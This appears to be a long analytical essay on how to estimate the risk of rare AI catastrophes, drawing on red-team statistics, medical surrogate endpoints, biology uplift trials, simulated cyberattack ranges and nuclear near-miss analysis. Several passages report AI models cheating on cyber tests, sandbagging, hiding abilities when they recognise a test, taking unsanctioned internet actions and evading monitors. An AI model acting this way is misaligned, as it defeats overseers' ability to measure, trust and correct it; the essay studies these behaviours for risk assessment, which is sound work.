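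Finding one harmful answer can be more informative than finding none, but only if the harm is rare. If the true rate is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, one harmful answer in 520 favours the higher rate by about 1.5 to 1, while no harmful answers favours the lower rate by 1.3 to 1. If the rate is either 1 in 100 or 1 in 200, one harmful answer favours the lower rate, because we would expect about five at the higher rate. A harmful answer that testers can reproduce also shows that the model can give it, a possibility that no number of clean results could rule out.

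These calculations assume that each prompt is an independent trial. But test designers often write many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur gives the example of prompts in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, which reduces the effective number of prompts to about 29 percent of the total. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then be equivalent to roughly 150 independent ones, and the upper bound would rise from 0.57 percent to about 2 percent.

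An expert who sends a model 100 messages, each based on its last reply, has carried out one trial. A second trial means starting again, preferably with a different expert. Counting each message as a trial would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company, and such companies could gain if developers paid for more skilled testing. However, the formulas are standard and anyone can check them. The harm rates Kaur puts into them are less certain.

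### Positive controls

Skilled testers can get far more evidence from a few attempts than a fixed list of prompts can provide. Suppose a team would succeed in getting dangerous help from an unsafe model 90 percent of the time, and would appear to succeed with a safe model 10 percent of the time. If the team tries once and fails, the likelihood ratio is

(1 − 0.9) ÷ (1 − 0.1) = 0.11.

This one failure would reduce the probability that the model is unsafe from 50 to 10 percent. According to Kaur, about 4,400 prompts from a fixed list would provide the same evidence about a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts.

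Now suppose that the team would report success 90 percent of the time with either kind of model. The ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.1, or 1, so the team's failure is no evidence of whether the model is safe. Judging how much a failure shows requires the team's success rates against both safe and unsafe models.

To measure that rate, the team needs a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous ability. If experts spend a week failing to get help with a weapon from a new model, the model might be unable to help, or the experts might be bad at asking. Having them try the same methods on the positive control would help separate these explanations. If they usually fail there too, their failure with the new model is not reassuring.

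Kaur writes that AI companies routinely build models suitable as controls but almost never report how often their testers succeed with them. Readers therefore can't tell how much a clean result proves. The control can also be misleading if the new model recognises the test and hides its ability while the control does not, because testers would then succeed more often with the control than with an equally dangerous new model. Even a well-controlled test may not measure the abilities an attacker needs.

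### Catastrophes that nobody survives to record

An empty record might also be misleading because nobody would be alive to record a catastrophe that killed everyone, so every record that anybody can examine contains no such event. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes people underestimate the risk of the worst natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions.

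If 1,000 planets have intelligent life and each has a 50 percent chance of a giant eruption during some period, 500 will have one on average. If inhabitants survive on only 10 percent of those planets, 550 planets will still be inhabited, and only 50 of them, or 9 percent, will have an eruption in their past. If the inhabitants took 9 percent as the chance of an eruption, their estimate would be too low by a factor of 5.5. The error grows as survival becomes less likely, and the paper concludes that history provides no reliable estimate for events that would certainly wipe out humanity.

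Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disagrees. He accepts that survivors will tend to find fewer past disasters than the true rate would suggest. But life's survival is itself evidence that the rate is low, and Thomas argues that the two effects cancel out.

To illustrate his argument, suppose the inhabitants of each planet are deciding whether it is dangerous, with the odds given above, or safe, with no chance of an eruption. They find no eruption in their planet's past.

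- The chance of surviving is 55 percent on a dangerous planet and 100 percent on a safe one, a likelihood ratio of 0.55.
- Among survivors, the chance of having had no eruption is 500/550, or 91 percent, on a dangerous planet and 100 percent on a safe one, a ratio of 0.91.
- Together the ratio is 0.55 × 0.91 = 0.5.

If eruptions killed nobody, the ratio would be the same, because half of the dangerous planets would have had no eruption. Survivors therefore need no correction if they count their survival as evidence. If they leave it out, they get the much weaker ratio of 0.91.

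The dispute is therefore about whether people may treat their own survival as evidence, given that they could never have observed their own extinction. The essay *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* tests this with a rule, favoured by some philosophers, that people should reason as if they were chosen at random from all the observers in their universe. In its example, humanity had a 1 percent chance of surviving the Cold War if the risk of nuclear extinction was high and a 90 percent chance if it was low. If high and low risk were equally likely at the start, survival reduces the probability that the risk was high from 50 percent to 1.1 percent. A commenter on the essay *Anthropically blind* argues more generally that death needs no special treatment in Bayes' rule.

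Thomas has the better argument, at least for a simple choice between a high and a low rate. A theory that made survival unlikely should lose support when people survive, even though they could not have observed their own extinction. But the disagreement hardly matters for AI yet. If extinction is the only catastrophe in question, counting 3.7 years of survival as evidence lowers the probability of the higher rate in the earlier example only from 50 to 49 percent.

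The argument also does not apply to most of the catastrophes that AI companies' frameworks describe. An attack that killed thousands of people would leave billions of survivors to record it. Ćirković and colleagues were also writing mainly about natural hazards with a long geological record, and they note that such records generally provide little information about dangers created by people. Where they see a bias, they recommend evidence from places where a disaster would not have killed the observers. For example, astronomers can count exploding stars in other galaxies, but nobody has found another civilisation whose experience with AI could provide similar evidence.

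## Can capability tests and human trials stand in for outcomes?

Developers can gather proxy evidence without waiting for a catastrophe by testing what a model can do or measuring how much it helps people in a trial. Medical researchers use similar substitutes because counting deaths can take years. They have a formal standard for when a substitute is good enough. In one well-known case, a substitute misled doctors and patients died.

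### Prentice's standard

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice wrote that a surrogate should "yield unambiguous information about differential treatment effects on the true endpoint". *Informed decision-making*, a review of methods for evaluating surrogates, sets out his central requirement, which in simplified notation is

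λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S).

Here λ is the rate at which the outcome (death, say) occurs at time t, S is the patient's surrogate measurements up to time t, and Z is the treatment. The treatment's entire effect on the outcome must show up in the surrogate, so once researchers know the surrogate, also knowing the treatment should not improve their estimate of the patient's risk.

In practice researchers check four conditions, which a study of multiple sclerosis, *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*, lists:

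1. The treatment improves the outcome.
2. The treatment improves the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the outcome are correlated.
4. After adjusting for the surrogate, the treatment has no significant effect on the outcome.

Only the second condition can be checked without outcome data. An AI developer can show that a new filter reduces the number of harmful answers, but it can't check the other conditions because there have been no catastrophes to study.

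The standard is hard to meet even in medicine. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls it conceptually important but "of limited usefulness in practice". One difficulty is that the fourth condition requires researchers to find no remaining effect, and a small trial can easily miss an effect that exists.

### The heart drugs that raised deaths

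After a heart attack, some people have frequent extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. These can develop into a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping, so it was reasonable to expect that suppressing the extra beats with a drug would prevent sudden deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested this. It enrolled 1,498 patients who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, 755 received encainide or flecainide and 743 received a placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial early, after an average of ten months. Patients on the drugs had died at 2.5 times the rate of those on the placebo (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). Their rate of death from irregular heartbeats was 3.6 times as high (1.7 to 7.9).

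The drugs suppressed the extra beats as intended, but they also made death from other irregular rhythms more likely, which the count of extra beats did not measure. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 4 in 100 patients die without treatment. Treating all 100 saves one of the four by suppressing extra beats, but the drug's other effects kill seven others. Ten die instead of four, although the surrogate, the count of extra beats, improves in every patient.

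*Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, especially in people with heart disease. Philosophers disagree about the lesson. Howick uses the case to argue that doctors should trust statistics from trials over reasoning about mechanisms. According to *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, Holman replies that the case shows massive bias from the drug industry's money and does not settle which kind of evidence is better. The early safety data give Holman some support, since anyone who took them seriously could already have known how the drugs could cause harm.

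An AI safeguard could fail in a similar way. GPT-6 Astra refused far more disguised requests for help with cyberattacks than its predecessor did, but it was harder to monitor, which might increase the risk. A developer that counted only refusals would have recorded only the improvement.

### Checking each link in a chain

If nobody can check whether a test score predicts catastrophe, researchers might be able to check the steps between them. For biological weapons, one possible sequence is that a model scores well on a test, the model helps a novice, the novice completes the laboratory work, someone attempts an attack, and the attack causes mass harm.

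| Link | How researchers could check it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A high score means real help for a novice | Compare novices with and without AI on written or computer-based tasks | Large gains |
| The help leads to completed laboratory work | Run the same comparison in a laboratory | Modest and uncertain gains with models from mid-2025 |
| Somebody with the ability attempts an attack | Study police and intelligence records | Number of serious attempts unknown |
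| The attempt causes mass harm | Study past attacks | No case involving AI |

CAST shows why good evidence for each link in a chain may not be enough to predict the outcome. The drugs reduced extra heartbeats, and extra heartbeats were associated with a higher risk of death, yet the drugs increased deaths through another route. A chain of evidence about how novices could use AI to cause mass harm also leaves out other routes, such as an expert using AI to work faster.

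Testing the individual steps toward a disaster is more useful for finding a step where the model doesn't help. If every route to a disaster requires laboratory work, and a model gives no useful help with that work, then the model adds little to the danger, however well it scores on written tests. A developer can make this argument without observing a catastrophe, but it needs a large enough trial, with participants as skilled as the likely attackers and a model as capable as the one it wants to release.

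### Trials with novices

The first link looks strong. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with access to AI models to novices with only the internet. On eight sets of computer-based tasks, those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). But the models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so a model's test score can overstate what a beginner will achieve with it.

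Results in the laboratory were much weaker. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with no human guidance beyond safety training and an introduction to using AI.

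Participants worked with a harmless virus on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether a person completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed all three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

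Other measures favoured AI more. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Hong and colleagues also pooled the five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced success or more than doubled it. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

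Even when researchers have measured an effect at each step, they cannot assume that the effects multiply. Cubing 1.42 would suggest that AI made completing all three core tasks about 2.9 times as likely, but the same statistical model gave an estimate of 1.32. The core tasks included assembling DNA, the only task that the AI group completed less often than the internet group. The AI models frequently suggested the wrong sequences and materials for it.

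#### How reassuring is the result?

Hong and colleagues planned their trial around success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Far fewer people finished, so the trial could have missed a substantial effect. They calculated that it had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

If someone thought beforehand that AI was equally likely to double the odds or to have no effect, the trial's null result should lower their probability of a doubling from 50 to 40 percent. A trial with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would find nothing 95 percent of the time if AI had no effect, and 64 percent of the time if it doubled the odds. The likelihood ratio for Bayes' rule is therefore 0.64 ÷ 0.95 = 0.67. The same calculation for a tripling lowers its probability from 50 to 22 percent. The null result is fairly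 good evidence against a very large effect in this group of people, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

Real attackers might get more or less help from AI than the participants did. The participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, all of which would be harder for somebody working alone. On the other hand, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People with more practice at using AI might have done better, as might trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question.

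The trial's most serious limitation is the age of the models it tested. Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. The results appeared in February 2026, when Anthropic was already releasing Opus 4.6. As of December, nobody appears to have published a similar laboratory trial with models released in 2026. The trial therefore provides little direct evidence about a model like Astra, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst-case risk from the most capable systems.

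The British government's summary of its AI Security Institute's findings was more alarming. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology in December 2025, stated that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously couldn't do. The announcement gives no success rates, and "non-experts" could mean people with more training than Hong's volunteers. Five of those volunteers completed the core tasks without AI, so someone succeeding with a model does not by itself show that the model made the difference.

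A larger trial, with roughly 350 people in each group, would have a 90 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent. Researchers could also repeat a fixed set of tasks with each new generation of models. If models with higher test scores reliably gave novices more help, the scores would become a better surrogate for that help, though still not for an attack.

### Simulated network attacks

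Tests of cyberattacks can come closer to the harm itself because an AI agent can carry out the attack, whereas a novice following biological instructions still has to do the work by hand. The lack of skill that limited Hong's participants therefore matters much less in a cyberattack.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and measures how far models can get through them without human help. One exercise, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this model became the first to finish it. A second exercise, Cooling Tower, involves industrial equipment. The third and hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no deliberately planted weaknesses.

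| Exercise | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
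| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The middle results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and the Zero Energy results come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Mathur gives the exact counts for the two Astra models in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and adds that an unrelated fault cut short one further run.

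AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The prediction failed the first time AISI used the test. Since specialists can be this wrong about a test they built, developers should be cautious about expert forecasts of when a model will cross a threshold.

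The newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was also cheaper to use. Its median cost per run was $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At $168 each, $10,000 would pay for about 60 runs. Cost matters to the third link in the chain because lower prices let more people try, and try more often.

#### From the exercise to a defended network

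Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI system was watching for the intruder and responding. AISI had also switched off some standard Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services most organisations rely on. A configuration error gave the models access to internal systems they were supposed to reach on their own, though they still had no login details. AISI had disabled the safeguards that would normally make the models refuse.

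In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or show that a model could evade a capable security team. But many real networks may be less secure than Zero Energy, and Haigh thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

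Twelve successes in twelve runs make a success rate below about 78 percent unlikely on this network. More runs there would not show how well a model performs against a defender who notices it and shuts it out. To measure that, AISI would have to add defenders and compare the results. In the next version, it plans to start some runs outside the network and others inside to separate two further questions.

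*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by a second tester, Irregular, also reports a large gain, with the average success rate on a set of complete attack scenarios rising from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 percent for Astra. The two organisations used different tests and both found Astra much more capable, but their results differ on how close it is to its limits. Astra completed every full run of Zero Energy but none of Irregular's hardest challenges.

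A simulated break-in is good evidence that a model could break into similar networks, but much weaker evidence that a break-in would lead to catastrophe. An attacker who controls a company's research computers has not yet disrupted a power grid or a financial system, and no exercise in the table includes people trying to limit the damage.

### Model organisms

Some harms that developers worry about would come from a model's own behaviour, without any attacker. To test whether their methods can detect such behaviour, researchers deliberately train models to misbehave. They call these models "model organisms", after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study in place of people, and use them as positive controls for the detection methods.

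AISI published an example in December 2025, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*. One team modified five models, training some of them to do worse on certain tests than they could. Another team tried to identify those models using ten methods, but could not do so reliably. Further training with a correct example of the task restored the missing ability. But it sometimes raised the other models' scores too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming.

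Such experiments let researchers estimate how often a method catches a hidden fault and how often it raises a false alarm. Without those estimates, readers would have to guess how much it meant when a developer reported finding no hidden faults.

The estimates are useful only if the artificial fault resembles one that could arise in ordinary training. Researchers can build only faults they have thought of, and they usually add them through a short period of extra training. This may leave clearer traces than a tendency that developed gradually, but if the researchers worked hard to hide the fault, it may be harder to find than one that arose in ordinary training.

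#### What animal tests achieved

Biologists have the same problem when they apply results from animals to people, and asbestos shows both the value and the limits of doing so. Mice live only two or three years, so an experiment can reveal a cancer long before it would appear in workers. The asbestos industry's unpublished results from mice, for example, correctly indicated that asbestos causes cancer at least six years before Doll's paper on lung cancer.

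Experiments on mice could not show how many workers would die at a given level of asbestos dust. People live longer than mice, breathe differently and often smoke, so regulators eventually based their estimates on human deaths. As long as the early results stayed in the industry's files, they also did nothing to help workers.

Animal evidence of inherited damage from radiation is harder to confirm in people. The damage appeared in fruit flies but not clearly in the children of atomic bomb survivors. The human effect may be smaller than the animal results suggested, or too small for the study of those children to detect. In both cases, the animals were more useful for identifying a possible harm than for measuring its size in people.

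Model organisms probably have the same strength and weakness. They can show that a kind of misbehaviour is possible and that a detection method misses it, but not how many released models misbehave in that way. There is also less reason to expect their results to carry over than with mice, which share much of their biology with people through common descent. A model with an artificial fault may produce the same behaviour as one with a natural fault through quite different internal processes.

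### Passing and failing a test

Completing a task shows that a model can do it under the test conditions, but a failure is harder to interpret. In April 2026, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower because it got stuck before the industrial part. By May, AISI had tested a later version of the same model, which completed the task in 3 of 10 attempts. Within weeks, the April failure was no longer evidence that Mythos Preview could not do the task, even though Anthropic had not released a new model.

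When a model fails a capability test, it may not be clear why. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a model that kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of The Last Ones and then stalled. It might have lacked the technical skill for the next step or been unable to keep following a long plan. Better software around the model could fix the planning problem much more easily than the lack of skill.

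Test results also depend on how many tokens (pieces of text that a model reads or writes) the testers allow. AISI limits some of its shorter tests to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, but says this understates what they can do. On the simulated networks, it allowed up to 100 million and thought that more would still have improved the results. AISI calls its findings on the two Astra models "a floor, not a ceiling" in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

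Because a model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested, OpenAI treats test results as lower bounds, and Anthropic has sometimes applied stricter safeguards when it could not rule out a dangerous ability. But a lower bound can only show that a model is above a threshold. Developers who release a model as below one are judging that nobody will get it to do much more than their testers did. They could support that judgement by publishing how much scores rise when skilled testers get more time and money.

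A high score can also mislead, because it may partly measure skill at cheating. In 2026 all five models that AISI checked cheated in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of runs on its cyber tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Testers can correct for this by reading the records of each run, as AISI did, and discarding the runs in which the model broke the rules.

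A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, or conceal what it can do. Anthropic responds by combining tests of the finished model with other evidence, such as how it trained the model and how earlier models behaved. This is better than relying on one source if the sources do not share a weakness. For instance, experience with earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed any misbehaviour, and for eleven months it did not notice that its biological weapons filters were switched off on its contractors' platforms.

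## Can near misses and risk models estimate the chance of an event that has never happened?

Near misses and risk models can produce a probability for an event that has never happened, but the accuracy of that probability depends on the estimates for the steps that have not yet gone wrong. Nuclear analysts take many of those estimates from the records of valves, pumps and generators. AI researchers have few such records and rely mostly on expert judgement, so their estimates of the chance of catastrophe could be badly wrong without anyone noticing.

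### How the NRC scores a near miss

A near miss, or precursor, is an event in which some, but not all, of the steps to a serious accident occur. In 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme to search the operating records of American nuclear plants for events that could have severely damaged a reactor's core if more equipment had failed. Outside reviewers had recommended this in 1978 (National Academy of Engineering, *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management*, 2004).

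The analysts use an event tree, a diagram that starts with something going wrong and branches at each barrier that could stop the accident. They count the barriers that failed in the actual event as failed, then calculate the probability that the others would fail too, which is called the event's conditional core damage probability. The NRC calls an event a precursor if this probability is at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

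A hypothetical reactor has lost its outside power supply. Its emergency generators fail 1 time in 50, its backup pump fails 1 time in 40, and its operators fail to restore power soon enough 1 time in 10. The core overheats only if all three fail.

| What happened after the power cut | Chance that the other barriers would fail | Conditional probability |
|---|---|---|
| Every barrier worked | 1/50 × 1/40 × 1/10 | 1 in 20,000 |
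| The generators failed | 1/40 × 1/10 | 1 in 400 |
| The generators and the pump failed | 1/10 | 1 in 10 |

The core stayed intact in all these cases, but the generator failure turned an ordinary precursor into a significant one. The calculation still uses the usual failure rates for barriers that worked, because they might have failed on another day.

Adding these probabilities gives an estimate of the accident rate. Suppose that 100 such reactors run for ten years and have 20 power cuts in which every barrier works and two in which the generators fail. The expected number of accidents is

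20 × 1/20,000 + 2 × 1/400 = 0.006

in 1,000 reactor-years, or about 1 in 170,000 per reactor-year. With no accidents on record, the rule of three would show only that the rate is probably below 1 in 333. The extra precision comes from knowing how often generators and pumps fail.

It also depends on plants reporting small failures. In 2024 they filed 165 event reports, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Analysts screened out 141 and studied the other 24. The NRC's screening excludes, for example, a component failure that leaves its backups intact.

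A single serious near miss can dominate such an estimate. In an invented record with 200 precursors at 1 in 100,000 and one at 1 in 10, the expected number of accidents is

200 × 1/100,000 + 1/10 = 0.102,

and the one serious event accounts for 98 percent of it. A mistake about that event could therefore distort the estimate for the whole industry.

By 2018 the NRC had found no significant precursor since 2002, when inspectors discovered severe corrosion in the reactor vessel lid at Davis-Besse in Ohio. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019) does list six lesser precursors for 2018 alone. The lack of significant precursors is better evidence of safety than sixteen years without a meltdown, because it shows that events rarely came close to one. But analysts can score only accidents that are included in the event tree.

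### The Reactor Safety Study and the later record

In 1975 a team led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen published the Reactor Safety Study, the first prominent attempt to calculate the risk of a reactor accident from the events that could cause it. The team listed sequences of equipment failures and human errors that could melt a core, then estimated the probability of each. Its median estimate was one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years.

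The core at Three Mile Island melted after American-style light-water reactors had run for only about 700 reactor-years. If the study's median was right, the chance of at least one melt by then was

1 − e^(−700/20,000) = 3.4 percent.

Rasmussen thought his estimate could be wrong by a factor of about ten in either direction. If the true rate was ten times higher, at 1 in 2,000, the chance of the accident rises to 30 percent, and it is hardly surprising. A 1978 review had warned that nobody could put limits on the study's uncertainty.

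Rasmussen also pointed out that the reactor at Three Mile Island differed from those his team had modelled, and Weinberg, in *Science and Its Limits*, accepted that this could explain most of the discrepancy. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but people had used the study to judge the safety of American reactors in general. If a model's defenders can exclude each new accident as a special case, the model becomes very hard to refute.

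Weinberg said that if the world's light-water reactors, which he put at 500, ran until 2000 without another meltdown, he would be 95 percent confident that the meltdown rate was no higher than 1 in 3,000. None melted down in that time, although there were fewer than 500 of them. The Chernobyl reactor, which exploded in 1986, was of a different type. In 2011, a tsunami led to meltdowns in three light-water reactors at Fukushima.

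By 2025 power reactors of all types had run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. The observed rate depends on what counts as an accident.

| What to count | Number | Observed rate | Compared with the 1975 median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cores that melted at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 5 times as high |
| Separate accidents at those plants | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 3 times as high |

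Counting cores makes sense for estimating how many reactors the world will lose, but counting accidents is better for statistical tests because one tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns. Including partial melts at early reactors, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, would raise the rate. Leaving out Chernobyl would lower the count, but an analyst would then also have to leave out the operating years of other reactors of different types.

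Both rates in the table are higher than Rasmussen's median but within his tenfold margin. This is a respectable result for a calculation made with so little experience, though some of the agreement may be luck, because many of these reactors were unlike the ones he studied. The study's estimates of deaths are harder to check. For its worst accident, it predicted 3,300 early deaths and 1,500 cancers a year among 10 million people. Almost all the cancers would come from doses below 10 mSv a year, too low for anyone to confirm the prediction by counting cases.

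### Near misses with AI

An event tree for AI might start with a model leaving its test environment. Later branches could cover whether the model reaches an important system, whether the developer's monitors stop it, whether the victim's defenders stop it, and whether the damage grows into a catastrophe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face passed the first branches of such a tree.

The remaining barriers are harder to estimate. As with Tokson's steps to extinction, analysts who disagree about each one can reach very different overall estimates. For a nuclear plant, records of similar equipment could greatly narrow that gap. But nobody has a comparable record of how often monitors miss an AI model that is trying to evade them, and a new model might evade them more easily.

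The analysts might not even agree on the barriers. An analyst worried about criminals would draw a different event tree from one worried about a model acting on its own, and the same incident could score highly on one tree and not appear on the other. AI developers have no agreed set of event trees, so analysts cannot yet calculate an accident rate from a public list of incidents.

Most reports of AI incidents also lack a denominator, the number of occasions on which something could have gone wrong. AISI's July 2026 tests of Mythos 5 are an exception. AISI found unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2 percent. If the runs were independent, the 95 percent interval would be roughly 4 to 15 percent. Repeated attempts at similar tasks tend to go wrong in similar ways, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

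This figure could fill in one branch of an event tree, for a model doing similar work with similar access. It is not the rate at which the model misbehaves for ordinary users, because AISI chose the tasks and gave the model internet access, whereas many ordinary users ask for things that give a model neither the means nor a reason to act on another system. An unsanctioned action may also be harmless. To estimate a rate for normal use, a developer would have to count comparable sessions in its own logs and check how many included unsanctioned actions.

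### What developers must report

California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents it covers involve actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A model that escapes from a test and injures nobody could therefore go unreported.

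The European AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The accompanying code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a 72-hour deadline.

These laws will help investigators after something has gone badly wrong, but they will not produce the data on everyday failures that the NRC uses. A nuclear operator may have to report a safety system that failed even if its backup was never needed. The AI equivalent would be a duty to report a switched-off filter, an open internet connection or a monitor that missed an attack, even when another barrier worked. Regulators would also need to know how often each barrier had worked, because a barrier that fails 20 times in 100 attempts is much less reliable than one that fails 20 times in a million.

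### When people take a near miss as proof of safety

More reports would help only if people interpreted them correctly. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked people to assess the manager of an unmanned space mission. Everyone read about the same decisions, but the mission succeeded in some versions, failed in others, and avoided failure only by luck in the rest. People rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much higher than after a failure.

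In another experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive during a dust storm. Those who knew that earlier drives through storms had ended safely were more willing to take the risk, although the experimenters gave everyone the same probability of damage. This was a game, so the size of the effect may be different for engineers with years of training. But the same mistake occurred with the space shuttle Challenger, whose earlier flights contributed to the neglect of warnings.

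An AI company could make the same mistake about a safeguard that fails without consequences. Anthropic found no clear malicious use when its biological weapons filters were off for eleven months on its contractors' platforms. On an event tree, the filters failed, and the lack of harm depended on the contractors, whom Anthropic had vetted. The same failure might have had a different result with less trustworthy users, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the filters were unnecessary.

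### Asking experts for the missing numbers

When records are missing, risk modellers ask experts for estimates. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) start with a scenario that specifies an attacker, a target and a method. They divide the attack into steps and estimate the risk without AI. They then choose tests that should reflect a model's ability at each step, and ask experts how a model with a given score would change the probabilities. They run a simulation that repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and combines them to produce a range for the total risk.

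The experts follow a procedure called IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. They give a range as well as a best guess, discuss their reasons, and can revise their answers before the modellers combine them. This reduces overconfidence and makes it easier to see why the experts disagree, but they still have no experience of an event that has never happened.

Suitable experts are also scarce, because few people understand both AI and, say, biological weapons. At a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), participants considered using professional forecasters or asking language models to play the part of experts. Some studies have found the models' estimates closely match those of humans, though others have found them unreliable in certain respects. Agreement with humans is useful when the humans have a record of accurate estimates, but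 nobody has such a record for catastrophes. A language model may also repeat what experts have already written.

Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked both human experts and language models about cyberattacks. The human panel covered only one of the paper's nine scenarios, in which attackers use ransomware to lock a small or medium-sized company's files until it pays.

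### A figure for AI-enabled cybercrime

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to turn different companies' thresholds into minimum standards that outsiders could check. For cyberattacks they used the formula

expected yearly harm = attempts × probability of success × damage per success.

For example, they assumed that criminals make 50,000 serious ransomware attacks on large companies each year. They supposed that a model as capable as Mythos Preview, if anyone could use it, would add another 10 percent. If 60 percent of the extra attacks succeeded and each cost $4 million, the harm would be

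5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year.

Adding nine other kinds of attack brought the total to $67.9 billion a year. This figure is less precise than it looks, because Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves and describe them as illustrative. They adjusted the ten categories to add up to an outside estimate of yearly cybercrime damage worldwide, which was $500 billion with a 90 percent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

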